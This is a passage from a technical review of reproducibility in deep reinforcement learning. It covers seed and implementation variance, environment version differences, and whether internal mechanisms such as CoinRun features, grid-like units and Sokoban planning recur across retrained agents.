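The agents in the second row shared all seeds and starting weights. They differed only because a graphics processor (GPU) may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding makes the totals differ slightly. This had no visible effect for tens of thousands of steps. Eventually, a rounding error changed which of two actions an agent chose, and the agents' training data became increasingly different. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a cascading effect.

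The ranking of the sources of variation is less certain than it looks, because it is based on one game and five agents per row. The choice of stored experience has the smallest effect on final scores but a fairly large one on best scores, where a single outlier inflated the spread. For final scores, the difference in spread between starting weights and GPU rounding was significant only at the lenient 10% level.

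Nagarajan and colleagues also ran their deterministic program on two machines with different processors, operating systems and library versions. Repeated runs on the same machine produced identical learning curves, but the curves differed between machines. Publishing a seed therefore does not replace publishing a checkpoint, because researchers who lose the weights of the agent they analysed may be unable to train that agent again.

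Exact repetition has become practical in some more demanding settings. Robotics researchers often train agents in the Gazebo simulator, which usually runs as a separate program and exchanges messages with the agent. The messages take varying amounts of time, so an action may arrive several physics steps late in one run and on time in the next. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) put the agent and the simulator into a single process, then trained a simulated quadrotor to hover using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a refinement of TRPO.

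Five runs with the same seed had identical weights at every saved checkpoint and a final return of 18.43. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27, or about 7% of the mean. The environment seed stayed the same in both groups, so this figure may understate the variation from changing every seed. The 7% is much smaller than the 44% for starting weights in Breakout, but the task, algorithm and length of training all differ, so the comparison doesn't show that training has become more stable.

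Deterministic training lets interpretability researchers repeat a run exactly and save extra checkpoints to see when a mechanism formed, but it does not reduce the differences between agents trained with different seeds.

### The same algorithm in different code

Many researchers take their training code from a public library. Henderson and colleagues ran three implementations of TRPO with the same settings. On HalfCheetah, the average return was 1,939 with the original code, 834 with a library called rllab and 205 with OpenAI's Baselines. On Hopper, Baselines had the highest return of the three. The gaps could come from details that papers seldom describe, such as how the code fits the network that estimates future return.

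*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of such details. PPO had outperformed TRPO, and researchers credited its *clipping* rule, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability too much in an update. But the standard PPO code also contained nine additions that the original PPO paper barely described or left out, including rescaling rewards, normalising observations, setting the starting weights in a special way and sometimes reducing the learning rate over time. Engstrom and colleagues trained both algorithms with and without additions of this kind, using at least 80 agents for each estimate.

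| Average return | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, plain | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO, plain | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

On each of two more simulated bodies, Walker2d and Humanoid, the largest effect of the additions was two to four times the largest effect of switching algorithms. On Humanoid, TRPO with the additions beat PPO. Engstrom and colleagues also removed the clipping rule from PPO and retuned the other settings. The return changed by no more than 6% on Hopper and Humanoid and fell by 13% on Walker2d.

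Implementation details matter for an agent's internals as well as its scores. A different initialisation scheme changes the weights from which learning begins, and normalising observations changes the numbers that reach the network's first layer. Networks in two papers may therefore receive different inputs in the same situation, even if both were trained with PPO.

Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of the libraries themselves in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*. They identified 23 papers, published between 2017 and 2024, that had treated different implementations of an algorithm as equivalent. To check that assumption, they trained five PPO agents with each of five libraries on each of 56 Atari games, using matched settings. The training took about 10,000 GPU hours.

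Half of the agents trained with Baselines, Stable Baselines3 or CleanRL scored higher than a professional human tester, compared with fewer than 15% of those trained with RLlib or Tianshou. The first three libraries performed about equally overall but differed significantly in nine games. Chance alone would produce about three such differences in 56 tests at the 5% level, so a few of the nine may not be real. Others are too large to dismiss, such as the one in Atlantis, where agents from Baselines averaged 2.09 million points, against 0.88 million for Stable Baselines3 and 0.95 million for CleanRL.

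The Atlantis gap came from a default setting. Baselines loaded the games through the Gym library, which allowed more than 108,000 frames per episode, while the other two used its successor, Gymnasium, which ended episodes at 108,000. When Hundal and colleagues set the same limit in all three, the Baselines average fell to 0.85 million, and the differences in three of the nine games disappeared. They also suspected two differences in how the libraries process gradients, the quantities that determine each weight update, but disabling those steps did not remove the discrepancies.

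The differences in six games remained unexplained. In Chopper Command, for example, Baselines still averaged about 900 points, while the other two libraries averaged between 5,500 and 6,100. The developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL later pointed to two more inconsistencies that might be responsible. Tianshou's developers traced its low scores to a misleading code example in their repository. A researcher who followed the example would have trained a weak agent even though the algorithm's own code was not at fault. RLlib's developers had not responded about its PPO scores when the paper appeared.

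Hundal and colleagues then tested whether changing the library could overturn a published conclusion. They repeated three of the HalfCheetah experiments behind Islam and colleagues' advice on DDPG settings, using the version of DDPG in Stable Baselines3. Updates based on 128 stored experiences still worked better than updates based on 32 or 64, but the largest network no longer beat every smaller one, and leaving rewards unscaled no longer gave an advantage.

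The change of code may not be the whole explanation. Both teams trained five agents per setting, and the split of ten HalfCheetah runs shows that averages of five can differ by chance alone. The original advice may have depended on its code, its seeds or both, so it was not reliable as a general claim about DDPG.

### The same environment name, different contents

Atari agents usually train in the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets a program play the games. In its original version, the same sequence of actions always produced the same game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) showed that an algorithm called the Brute could exploit this by recording the sequences it had tried and following the best one found so far. On Space Invaders, the Brute averaged 1,432 points, more than twice a DQN's 673.

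The paper then introduced *sticky actions*. At each step, the game repeats the agent's previous action with probability ς, normally 0.25, and otherwise carries out the new one. After training under this rule, the Brute averaged 148 points on Space Invaders and the DQN 687. The agent sees the same kind of images as before, but its actions may be delayed. A policy that depends on exact timing will therefore often fail, so training favours policies that react to the screen.

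The effect of sticky actions on ordinary agents varies. DQN's scores barely changed in the five games the paper tested. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a training library, reports that sticky actions usually lowered the scores of DQN and of an improved version called Rainbow, but Rainbow stayed ahead. In Nagarajan and colleagues' experiment, Breakout scores averaged 29 with sticky actions and between 109 and 147 without them, although the sticky-action agents also had a different exploration schedule and evaluation procedure. A paper that says only that its agent plays Breakout omits whether the game used sticky actions, which can change both the score and what the agent needs to learn.

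In another case, the environment's name stayed the same, but some information was missing from the agent's observations. Ant is a four-legged robot simulated in MuJoCo, a physics program. In versions 2 and 3 of the environment, the agent observes 111 numbers at each step. The first 27 describe its body and joints, and the other 84 give the contact forces on 14 body parts, six for each.

Users reported on GitHub that all 84 contact-force values in Ant-v2 were always zero with MuJoCo 2.0. In *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2*, JamesKCS (2022) ran ten million random steps and still never saw a non-zero value. Gymnasium's documentation now warns about the problem and recommends an older version of the software that connects Python to MuJoCo. Two teams could both report training on Ant-v2 even though only one of their agents could sense contact with the ground.

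| Version of Ant | Contact forces that the agent observes | Length of observation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3, older MuJoCo | 84 | 111 |
| 2 and 3, newer MuJoCo | 84, all zero | 111 |
| 4 | None, unless the user requests them | 27, or 111 on request |
| 5 | 78 | 105 |

Version 5 omits the six constant values for the ground. MO-Gymnasium, a related library, therefore lists 105 numbers for its environment based on version 5. According to Gymnasium, results from versions 2 and 3 are comparable with those from version 4 for all bodies except Ant and Humanoid.

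A finding such as "this unit detects when a foot touches the ground by reading the contact forces" could be true of an agent trained with the older MuJoCo, but not of one trained with the newer version. The fault also affects the agent's weights. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to its input, so a weight attached to a constant zero receives no updates from the reward. That weight keeps its random starting value unless training includes a penalty that shrinks all weights. If someone later runs the agent with the older MuJoCo, 84 inputs that were always zero during training will reach the network through untrained weights.

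### What returns leave open about internals

Nearly all of these experiments measured return, but agents with similar returns can have very different internals. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, the DQN averaged 32.2 points in the game Freeway with no sticky actions. A much simpler method, which adds up weighted image features that its designers specified in advance, averaged 32.1. The DQN learns its own features over several layers, so the two agents cannot work the same way in detail.

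An agent with a high return may not have learned the intended behaviour. Henderson and colleagues describe a simulated swimmer that can earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. Its learning curve would suggest that it is learning to swim, and only a video would show that it isn't. A researcher who looked for a swimming mechanism in this agent would be trying to explain something it doesn't do.

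Agents with the same mechanism, or even the same weights, can get different returns. Each of Clary and colleagues' Q\*bert agents had two typical scores, so one network could look like two agents of very different ability in two short evaluations. In Atlantis, an agent that survives to the frame limit will score more under a longer limit without any change in its policy.

A spread of 7% or 44% in return therefore doesn't show how much mechanisms vary between seeds, which could be more or less. Return is still useful in a retraining test because it shows whether each new agent learned the task. If a researcher looks for a planning mechanism in a retrained agent that plays badly and doesn't find one, that is weak evidence about agents that play well. Not finding one in an agent that matches the original's return is much stronger evidence against a recipe claim. Researchers can leave out weak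 agents if they say so, but the claim then covers only agents from the recipe that reach the stated return.

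## Experiments that retrain agents and compare their internals

Measuring how much mechanisms vary between training runs requires training several networks and examining the internals of each. Besides work on planning in Sokoban, researchers have done this for a platform game, for networks that track their own position, and for agents in small mazes. Whether a finding repeats depends on how closely the networks have to match. Broad tendencies have mostly reappeared in new runs, but particular kinds of unit have appeared in some runs and not others, depending on the training recipe and sometimes on the seed.

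### More levels, more readable features

In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin while avoiding saws, enemies and lava. The game builds its levels at random, so researchers can train an agent on a hundred levels or on an almost unlimited number. In 2020, a team trained a network on the game for about two billion steps with PPO and looked for features that responded to recognisable objects.

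The team calculated how much each part of a middle layer raised or lowered the agent's estimate of its future return. It then combined the layer's channels, which are separate maps of the image, into a small number of features, including one that responded to coins and another that responded to saws. To test the saw feature, the team edited the weights so that the agent could not use it. Collisions with saws then ended 12.76% of levels instead of 0.37%, and failures from other causes barely changed. When the team instead made saws invisible to the original agent, collisions with them ended 32.20% of levels, so the network must have had other ways of detecting saws.

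Those results concern one checkpoint, but the team also proposed a hypothesis about training recipes, the *diversity hypothesis*. It holds that a network usually develops readable features of a given kind, such as features for objects, if and only if its training data vary enough in that respect. An agent that sees only 100 levels can do well by memorising them. In one such agent, the estimate of future return rose smoothly through the level, which suggests that the agent had memorised how many steps remained, and its features picked out irrelevant background objects. An agent trained on 100,000 levels can't rely on memorising them and has to recognise a saw wherever it appears. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects much more than their appearance, and the team found readable features for objects but not for finer visual patterns.

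To test the hypothesis, the team trained 14 agents, two on each of seven different numbers of levels. Two researchers independently rated eight features of each agent without being told how many levels it had trained on. They counted a feature as readable if it focused consistently on the same kind of object and its effect on the estimated return made sense.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed (run 1, run 2) | Features readable in run 1 (rater A, rater B) | Features readable in run 2 (rater A, rater B) |
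|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62%, 64% | 53%, 9% | 15%, 4% |
| 300 | 67%, 68% | 23%, 9% | 14%, 6% |
| 1,000 | 75%, 73% | 11%, 10% | 15%, 21% |
| 3,000 | 90%, 90% | 45%, 26% | 24%, 45% |
| 10,000 | 98%, 97% | 90%, 56% | 54%, 73% |
| 30,000 | 99%, 99% | 75%, 90% | 90%, 84% |
| 100,000 | 99%, 99% | 91%, 70% | 96%, 78% |

The overall trend repeated, with each rater seeing a large rise in the share of readable features in each run. Averaged over both runs and both raters, that share rose from 20% with 100 levels to 84% with 100,000. The ratings are too noisy to show how much two agents trained the same way differ. At 10,000 levels, rater A found run 1 far more readable than run 2, while rater B found the opposite. The team also counted readable features without matching them between runs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a second agent would have the same saw feature as the first.

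The team listed other weaknesses. The raters could partly guess the number of levels from the smoothness of the graphs, and they stopped rating once the trend looked clear. The team called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

One of the team's experiments also counted against a simple reading of the hypothesis. Feature visualisation, a method that generates an image to activate a chosen unit strongly, had produced only clouds of colour in most layers. The team retrained the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated object images, which should have helped if visual variety were enough, but it made no noticeable difference. The team suggested that CoinRun demands so little visual skill that an agent can still rely on shortcuts, and that variety may have to be judged against what the task requires. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because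 researchers would need a way to decide whether the data are varied enough before they look for readable features.

### Grid-like units in networks that track position

Grid cells are neurons in the brains of rodents and other mammals. Each one fires whenever the animal is at one of many points that form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. Neuroscientists link these cells to *path integration*, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. In 2018, Banino and colleagues reported in *Nature* that units with similar firing patterns had emerged in an artificial network trained on path integration, as part of their work on navigation agents.

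The networks at the centre of the resulting debate learn from correct positions, not from reward, so they are not complete reinforcement learning agents. They receive velocities and have to output their position in a form that researchers choose. Banino and colleagues used outputs modelled on place cells, neurons that each fire around one location. If output *i* has its centre at *c*ᵢ and the true position is *x*, its target value is

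*P*ᵢ = exp(−‖*x* − *c*ᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖*x* − *c*ⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

so outputs with nearby centres should be the most active. The width σ is also the researchers' choice.

Such choices affect what the network learns internally. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) trained a similar network with high and low learning rates, which set the size of each weight update, and with strict and loose gradient clipping, which limits unusually large updates. Triangular lattices appeared only with a low learning rate and strict clipping. Square lattices began to appear at the high learning rate and became common when clipping was also removed. When the place-cell outputs covered only part of the room, no clear lattice appeared, although the network still learned its task well. Grid-like patterns also appeared in a network without memory that worked out its position from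 single images. The results show that grid-like units depend on particular settings, despite the paper's title, and that a network can develop them without path integration.

In 2022, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete reported a much larger test, with more than 11,000 trained networks, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They varied the architecture, learning algorithm, seed and form of the position target, and concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grid-like units before. A network passed the navigation test if its position error was below 10 cm in an arena 2.2 metres wide. It counted as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit's activity map had a high grid score, which measures whether the map looks the same after a 60-degree rotation. Most networks learned to track their position, but few had even one such unit.

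The form of the position target made the largest difference:

| What the network had to output | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| Coordinates, either Cartesian or polar | No |
| Place cells with a single bump of activity each | No |
| Place cells with a bump surrounded by a trough, in one particular form | Yes, for suitable widths |
| The same, but with varied widths and several bumps per cell | No |

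Networks in the last row tracked their position as accurately as those in the row above. Real place cells also vary in width and often have several bumps, so the target that removed the grid-like units was the more realistic one.

Schaeffer and colleagues explain the role of the trough with a formula from older models of grid cells. Suppose that two points a distance *d* apart influence each other by

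*f*(*d*) = α_E exp(−*d*² / 2σ_E²) − α_I exp(−*d*² / 2σ_I²)

where the first term is a narrow zone of excitation and the second is a wider zone of inhibition. In one dimension, the wave of activity that grows fastest has a frequency *k*\* given by

*k*\*² = 2 / (σ_E² − σ_I²) · ln(α_E σ_E³ / α_I σ_I³)

and its peaks are 2π/*k*\* apart. If σ_E is 10 cm, σ_I is 20 cm and α_E is four times α_I, the peaks are 92 cm apart, and doubling both widths moves them 185 cm apart. Without inhibition, the strongest frequency is zero and there are no repeated peaks. In the trained networks, correlations between the target outputs play the part of *f*. Researchers who choose the target therefore largely choose whether a lattice can form and how far apart its points will be. In the sweep, the spacing did grow with the width of the target, so it could not serve as an independent prediction about the brain.

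Several papers from another group described a target made by subtracting one bump from another of equal height, but their released code normalised each bump across all the outputs before subtracting. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the target as described, no grid-like units appeared. Anyone who had reimplemented the method from the text would have failed to reproduce the finding without knowing why.

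Second, the team trained 1,086 networks on targets that combined bumps of different heights. Only one had better grid scores than networks trained on the usual target, and two others with the same settings as that one but different seeds scored poorly. A researcher who had trained only the successful network would have had good evidence for a claim about that checkpoint but a misleading impression of the training recipe. Since this network was the best of more than a thousand, it's not surprising that its result didn't repeat.

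Defenders of the original idea argue that the failures were predictable. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues use the mathematics of pattern formation to explain why networks develop triangular lattices when their activity cannot be negative and their training targets have a suitable trough. Their reply to the sweep, *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022), argues that this theory correctly predicts when grid cells emerge robustly and when they are absent.

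The sweep's results are consistent with the second half of that statement. The first half is disputed because most networks that used the subtracted bumps didn't develop a lattice, even in the region where the theory allows one. The critics published two more papers in 2023. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* restates their view that path-integrating networks almost never learn grid-like units unless researchers build them in by other means, and *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* questions the theory itself.

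A recent review, *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026), does not treat sensitivity to settings as a decisive objection, because the brain might use the settings that work. Dorrell and Whittington consider the targets a bigger problem, since place cells with a surrounding trough fit recordings from animals less well than plain bumps do. They still think path integration is part of the explanation, and that models do best when they combine it with a nonlinear code for position and biological limits such as non-negative activity.

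The point about settings is reasonable in neuroscience, where evolution could have fixed them, but it is less useful for predicting what a newly trained network will contain. The general claim that networks trained to path-integrate develop grid cells is false. A narrower claim has to specify the target, the constraint on activity, the training settings and the success rate over seeds.

Newer models do not remove the need for that success rate. Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, trained a network of 2,048 units to predict its next sensory observation from its own motion and incomplete earlier observations. They gave it no position target at all. The network they describe in most detail had 58 grid-like and 307 place-like units. Ten runs with different seeds gave these counts:

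| Type of unit | Average count | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-like | 30.0 | 19.2 | 64% |
| Place-like | 299.4 | 4.9 | 2% |

The number of place-like units was therefore almost the same in every run, but the number of grid-like units varied widely, and the featured network had nearly twice the average. Part of this spread may come from the grid-score cut-off, since lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 in the featured network raised the count from 58 to 542. Wang and colleagues say that all the networks developed units with repeating fields roughly like those of grid cells, which is a weaker claim than saying that all of them developed a similar number of clear lattices.

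They also trained the network under 1,000 combinations of noise, memory decay and missing input. Place-like units appeared under almost every combination, while grid-like units were more common with high noise and failed to form when too much of the input was missing. Each combination had its own seed, so a difference between two neighbouring combinations could be due to the settings or to chance.

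The same caution applies to an experiment that removed Dale's law from the network, the constraint that a unit's outgoing connections are all excitatory or all inhibitory. Without it, the number of grid-like units fell from 58 to 3, and the patterns became irregular. The change in pattern suggests a real effect, but 58 was unusually high. The average over ten seeds was 30, and 3 is 1.4 standard deviations below that. Training several seeds without the constraint would better show how much it matters.

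### Comparing agents through similarities between situations

Grid scores can show whether two networks have the same kind of unit, but many concepts have no such signature. *Representational similarity analysis*, a method from neuroscience, compares networks by which situations produce similar activations within each one, so it requires neither a signature nor a way to match units between networks.

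Take a two-by-two board with the start at the bottom left and the goal at the top right. From the bottom-right square the best move is up, and from the top-left square it is right. Up and right are equally good from the start, and suppose that two trained agents both go up. Each agent has two units, with these activations:

| Square | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Bottom right | (0, 1) | (5, 12) |
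| Top left | (5, 12) | (1, 0) |

The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular:

cos(*a*, *b*) = *a* · *b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

For the bottom-right and top-left squares in agent 1, this is (0 × 5 + 1 × 12) / (1 × 13), or 0.92. Doing the same for every pair gives one matrix for each agent:

| Agent 1 | Start | Bottom right | Top left |
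|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Top left | 0.38 | 0.92 | 1 |

| Agent 2 | Start | Bottom right | Top left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0.92 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Top left | 0 | 0.38 | 1 |

Agent 1 has similar activations in the bottom-right and top-left squares, which are mirror images of each other and equally far from the goal. Agent 2 has similar activations in the start and bottom-right squares, where it makes the same move. Swapping an agent's two units would not change its matrix. The agents take equally short routes, so their returns would not reveal the difference in their activations.

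Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, found this contrast between two standard algorithms. They trained one network with DQN, which estimates returns, and another with PPO, which adjusts action probabilities directly. The networks had the same layers up to their outputs, and both learned to cross a maze with six two-way choices.

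The DQN network had similar activations in positions that were equivalent under the maze's symmetries, while the PPO network had similar activations in positions with the same best move. This fits what each algorithm has to learn, since equivalent positions have equal expected returns but may require different moves. The two kinds of similarity are unlikely to have been confused, because only 5% of the pairs of positions that shared a best move were also equivalent under the symmetries.

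Another difference is that DQN learns from stored experience, while PPO learns from what its current policy has just done. To separate the effect of this difference from that of the learning objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained a network with deep SARSA, which estimates returns as DQN does but learns from current experience as PPO does. They did this in a smaller maze, where they also retrained DQN and PPO. SARSA's similarities resembled DQN's, which supports their view that the objective is responsible.

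The main contrast between DQN and PPO also appeared in two other environments, but some details differed. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, each network had similar activations when it chose the same action, but only DQN's activations were more alike than usual in mirror-image situations. In the video game Pong, DQN's activations were only slightly more alike in mirror-image situations, and PPO's activations grouped by action only in layers close to the output. These results support the claim that DQN encodes the task's symmetries more than PPO does better than they support claims about where in the network this happens or how strong it is.

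The first maze comparison used one network per algorithm, so it cannot show how much two PPO agents differ. Similar results in several environments make it less likely that the contrast between algorithms came from an unusual seed, but they don't measure how often the contrast would fail to appear in retrained agents. Halvagal and colleagues did use three seeds to study learning in new Atari games. DQN agents scored higher after earlier training on another game in five of six pairings, although one of the gains was only 0.01 points, and PPO agents did so in one of six. The researchers describe the link between these results and internal similarities as a correlation and say that more seeds would be preferable.

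Whether two agents count as having the same internal structure also depends on how strict the comparison is. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks possible comparisons by strictness. Suppose a retrained version of agent 1 had similarities between squares of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 where the original had 0, 0.38 and 0.92. The two would agree on which squares are most alike and on the order of all the similarities, but not on their sizes. A researcher who tested only nearest neighbours would report a perfect match. A claim that two agents have the same representation is incomplete without specifying which of these properties they share.

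### Runs that settle on different policies

Agents trained with the same recipe can also diverge because each one gathers its own training data. In *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) built a small task in which an early preference for one action changes what the network represents, and that representation then strengthens the preference.

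The agent first chooses between two branches, S and E. Two of three features then become active, and the agent has to report their values. Branch S activates either features 1 and 3 or features 2 and 3, while branch E activates either features 1 and 3 or features 1 and 2. The network has only two dimensions for three features, so it can't make all their directions perpendicular. If two features share a direction, an overlap called *superposition*, the agent makes errors whenever both are active.

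An agent that always chooses S never needs features 1 and 2 at the same time, so the best arrangement for its data lets them share. An agent that always chooses E does best if features 2 and 3 share. With a bonus of 0.5 for choosing E, the expected returns are:

| Features that share a direction | Return on S | Return on E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | 0.5 |

Under either arrangement, the agent earns more from the branch it already prefers. An agent on S would do better if it switched to E and relearned its features, but with its current features it does badly when it visits E, which pushes it back towards S.

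*From Plato to Aristotle* derives what this implies for agreement between runs. Suppose that each network always has the best features for its current policy, and that a run has probability *q* of starting on the side that leads to S. Two independent runs then end with the same overlaps between features with probability

*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

If *q* is 0.5, two runs agree half of the time, and if it is 0.1, they agree 82% of the time. Agreement is least likely when the starting policies are evenly divided. Training longer doesn't make it more likely in this model, because each run has already settled on a stable policy.

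Shi and colleagues tested the mechanism with PPO and more flexible networks. They started 100 runs with a low probability of choosing E and another 100 with a high one, and kept some experience of both branches in the training data. When the networks had two dimensions, only 4 of the 100 low-start runs ended up preferring E, compared with all 100 high-start runs. Interference between features was strongest, on average, for the pair that only E activates in the low-start agents and for the pair that only S activates in the high-start agents. When the networks had 64 dimensions, interference was small in both groups and every run ended up preferring E. The disagreement therefore came from both limited capacity and different starting preferences.

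The experiment shows that a policy can shape a representation, but it does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary training. The task is tiny, and the researchers set the starting preferences themselves. Changing only the seed might leave every run on the same side, in which case *q* in the formula would be close to 0 or 1 and the runs would nearly always agree. *From Plato to Aristotle* suggests replaying stored experience from both branches as one way to make agreement more reliable, since under certain conditions this leads every run to the better branch.

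A retraining test should record each agent's behavior as well as its reward. If a mechanism appears in half of the retrained agents, the two halves may have learned different policies, and reporting the result separately for each policy would be more informative than an overall average. Confirming that agents agree also takes many runs. *From Plato to Aristotle* counts agreement as reliable only if at least 29 separate pairs of runs all agree, which requires 58 trained networks and puts the lower bound on the agreement rate at about 90%. The CoinRun experiment had only one pair for each number of levels.

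## Planning in Sokoban agents, studied by two teams

The best-tested claim about a mechanism inside a reinforcement learning agent is that a recurrent network trained only on reward to play Sokoban stores a plan of future box pushes and acts on it. Two teams trained their own networks, read plans from them and edited those plans. One team also looked for the same structures in networks trained with new seeds. The teams broadly agree about the planned box pushes, but their success rates for editing the agent's own planned moves range from 7% to 99%.

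### Signs of planning in behaviour

A Sokoban player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained several kinds of network on 900,000 levels to see whether an agent could learn to handle this without a built-in planning procedure. The training was *model-free*, meaning that no part of the network was trained to predict how the board would look after a move.

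Their best network was a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), whose memory has the same layout as the board. Each layer stores several maps of the board, called *channels*, with one number per square in each. The agents in the later interpretability work have 32 channels per layer. To update a square, a layer combines the values in the three-by-three block around it, using the same weights, or *kernel*, everywhere on the board. Information therefore spreads mostly one square at a time, although a shortcut sends each channel's average and maximum to every square. DRC(3,3), the version that both teams studied most closely, has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each pass is called a *tick*, and the memory carries over to the next move.

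Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects. They expected a planner to cope with new levels, learn from little data and benefit from extra time to think. After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unseen levels, compared with 96% for a ResNet, a large network without memory, and 56% for a network designed around a planning algorithm. When DRC(3,3) trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on unseen levels than on its training levels. For the smaller DRC(1,1), the gap was 33.5 points. DRC(3,3)'s performance also fell by only 3.5% when levels had seven boxes instead of the usual four.

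To test the effect of thinking time, the researchers made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board didn't change, but the network kept computing. Five trained networks solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels this way, while a simpler recurrent network without a board-shaped memory did not improve.

A planner would behave like this, but so might a network with many learned rules that take several ticks to apply. Deciding between these explanations required examining the network's internals.

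### Steering one agent onto a longer route

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained one DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps, and it then solved 97.3% of unseen levels. At the second layer, their probes' F1, averaged over the possible answers, was about 86 for the direction from which the agent steps onto a square and 93 for the direction in which a box leaves it. Probes that read the raw board scored 23 and 25.

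They also tested whether the agent instead stores an ordered list of moves, with entries such as "left in three moves' time". Probes for that list had 64 times as many weights but did only slightly better than the baseline. The agent's plan therefore seems more like a map with an arrow on each square than a list of moves.

To test whether the agent uses this map, Bush and colleagues drew two types of level, one with a short and a long route for the agent and one with a short and a long route for a box. Without intervention, the agent chooses the short route. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to every square of the short route at every step. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent or box had set off along it. An attempt succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They drew 25 designs for each type and made eight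 versions of each design by rotation and reflection, giving 200 levels of each type.

| Layer edited | Agent's route: trained probes | Agent's route: random probes | Box's route: trained probes | Box's route: random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure is an average over five probes applied to the same agent, so the paper's margins, such as 80.6 ± 2.4, show the variation between probes, not between agents. The 200 levels include rotations, which makes them less varied than 200 distinct levels, although the rotations do check that the edits work in all four directions.

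The random probes changed the agent's route more often than one might expect. At layer 3 their average success rate was 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points. A spread that large means at least one of the five random probes succeeded in more than two thirds of attempts. Disturbing the short path may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it, whatever the added vector represents. The box result at layer 3 is more convincing, because random probes almost never produced it.

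The edits could also improve the agent's play. In another 200 levels, the agent's first push normally blocked a corridor it needed later, and the agent solved none of these levels without extra thinking time. Adding vectors that represented entering the corridor, or pushing the box out of the way, led it to solve levels it had failed. This result is harder to attribute to disruption alone, since a disrupted agent would rarely solve a difficult level by accident.

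### A second team and harder levels

Taufeeque and colleagues worked at the same time on networks they had trained themselves. The two teams were not wholly independent, since Adrià Garriga-Alonso co-wrote both papers and the second team adapted the layout of its probes and some of the probed concepts from the first team's work. But they used different networks, levels and intervention methods.

The second team trained five networks of each architecture for about two billion steps and picked one of each for detailed study. The team had difficulty matching the 2019 training results. Their learning curves agreed with the published ones for DRC(3,3) and the ResNet, but DRC(1,1) was less stable than in the original. Six extra thinking steps raised DRC(3,3)'s success rate by 4.7%, close to the 5% that Guez and colleagues had found, so the reimplementation reproduced the behavioural finding.

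For the causal test, Taufeeque and colleagues used Sokoban's standard hard levels, which an earlier DRC(3,3) agent had failed to solve in ten attempts. At 24,000 data points, they edited the activations at a single square and checked whether the agent's action changed accordingly. The box probe succeeded in 49.3% of cases and the agent-move probe in 7.1%. The agent-move probe did only slightly better than the probes for the next box (5.5%) and the next target (4.6%), which had little causal effect.

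Some of the box failures seemed to occur because the requested push would have ruined the level. The researchers therefore added a more lenient measure, in which they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious deadlock. On this measure, the box probe scored 82.5% and the agent-move probe 20.7%.

Allowing three tries would raise the scores even if deadlocks had no effect. If each try succeeded independently at the original rate, at least one of the three would succeed 87% of the time for boxes (1 − (1 − 0.493)³) and 20% of the time for agent moves. The observed scores are close to these figures, so the lenient count is compatible with the deadlock explanation but gives it little support.

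The same team found a behavioural sign that the network needs time to plan. Their agent could not stand still, and it sometimes walked in circles near the start of a level, even though each step reduced its reward. Forcing it to wait for six steps first removed about 75% of this early circling. The team then trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, with three seeds for each penalty size. As the penalty shrank, standing still replaced more of the circling, which suggests that most of the circling served to gain time.

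### Why the results for agent moves differ

The two success rates for agent moves, at least 90% and 7.1%, measure different things in different networks.

| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
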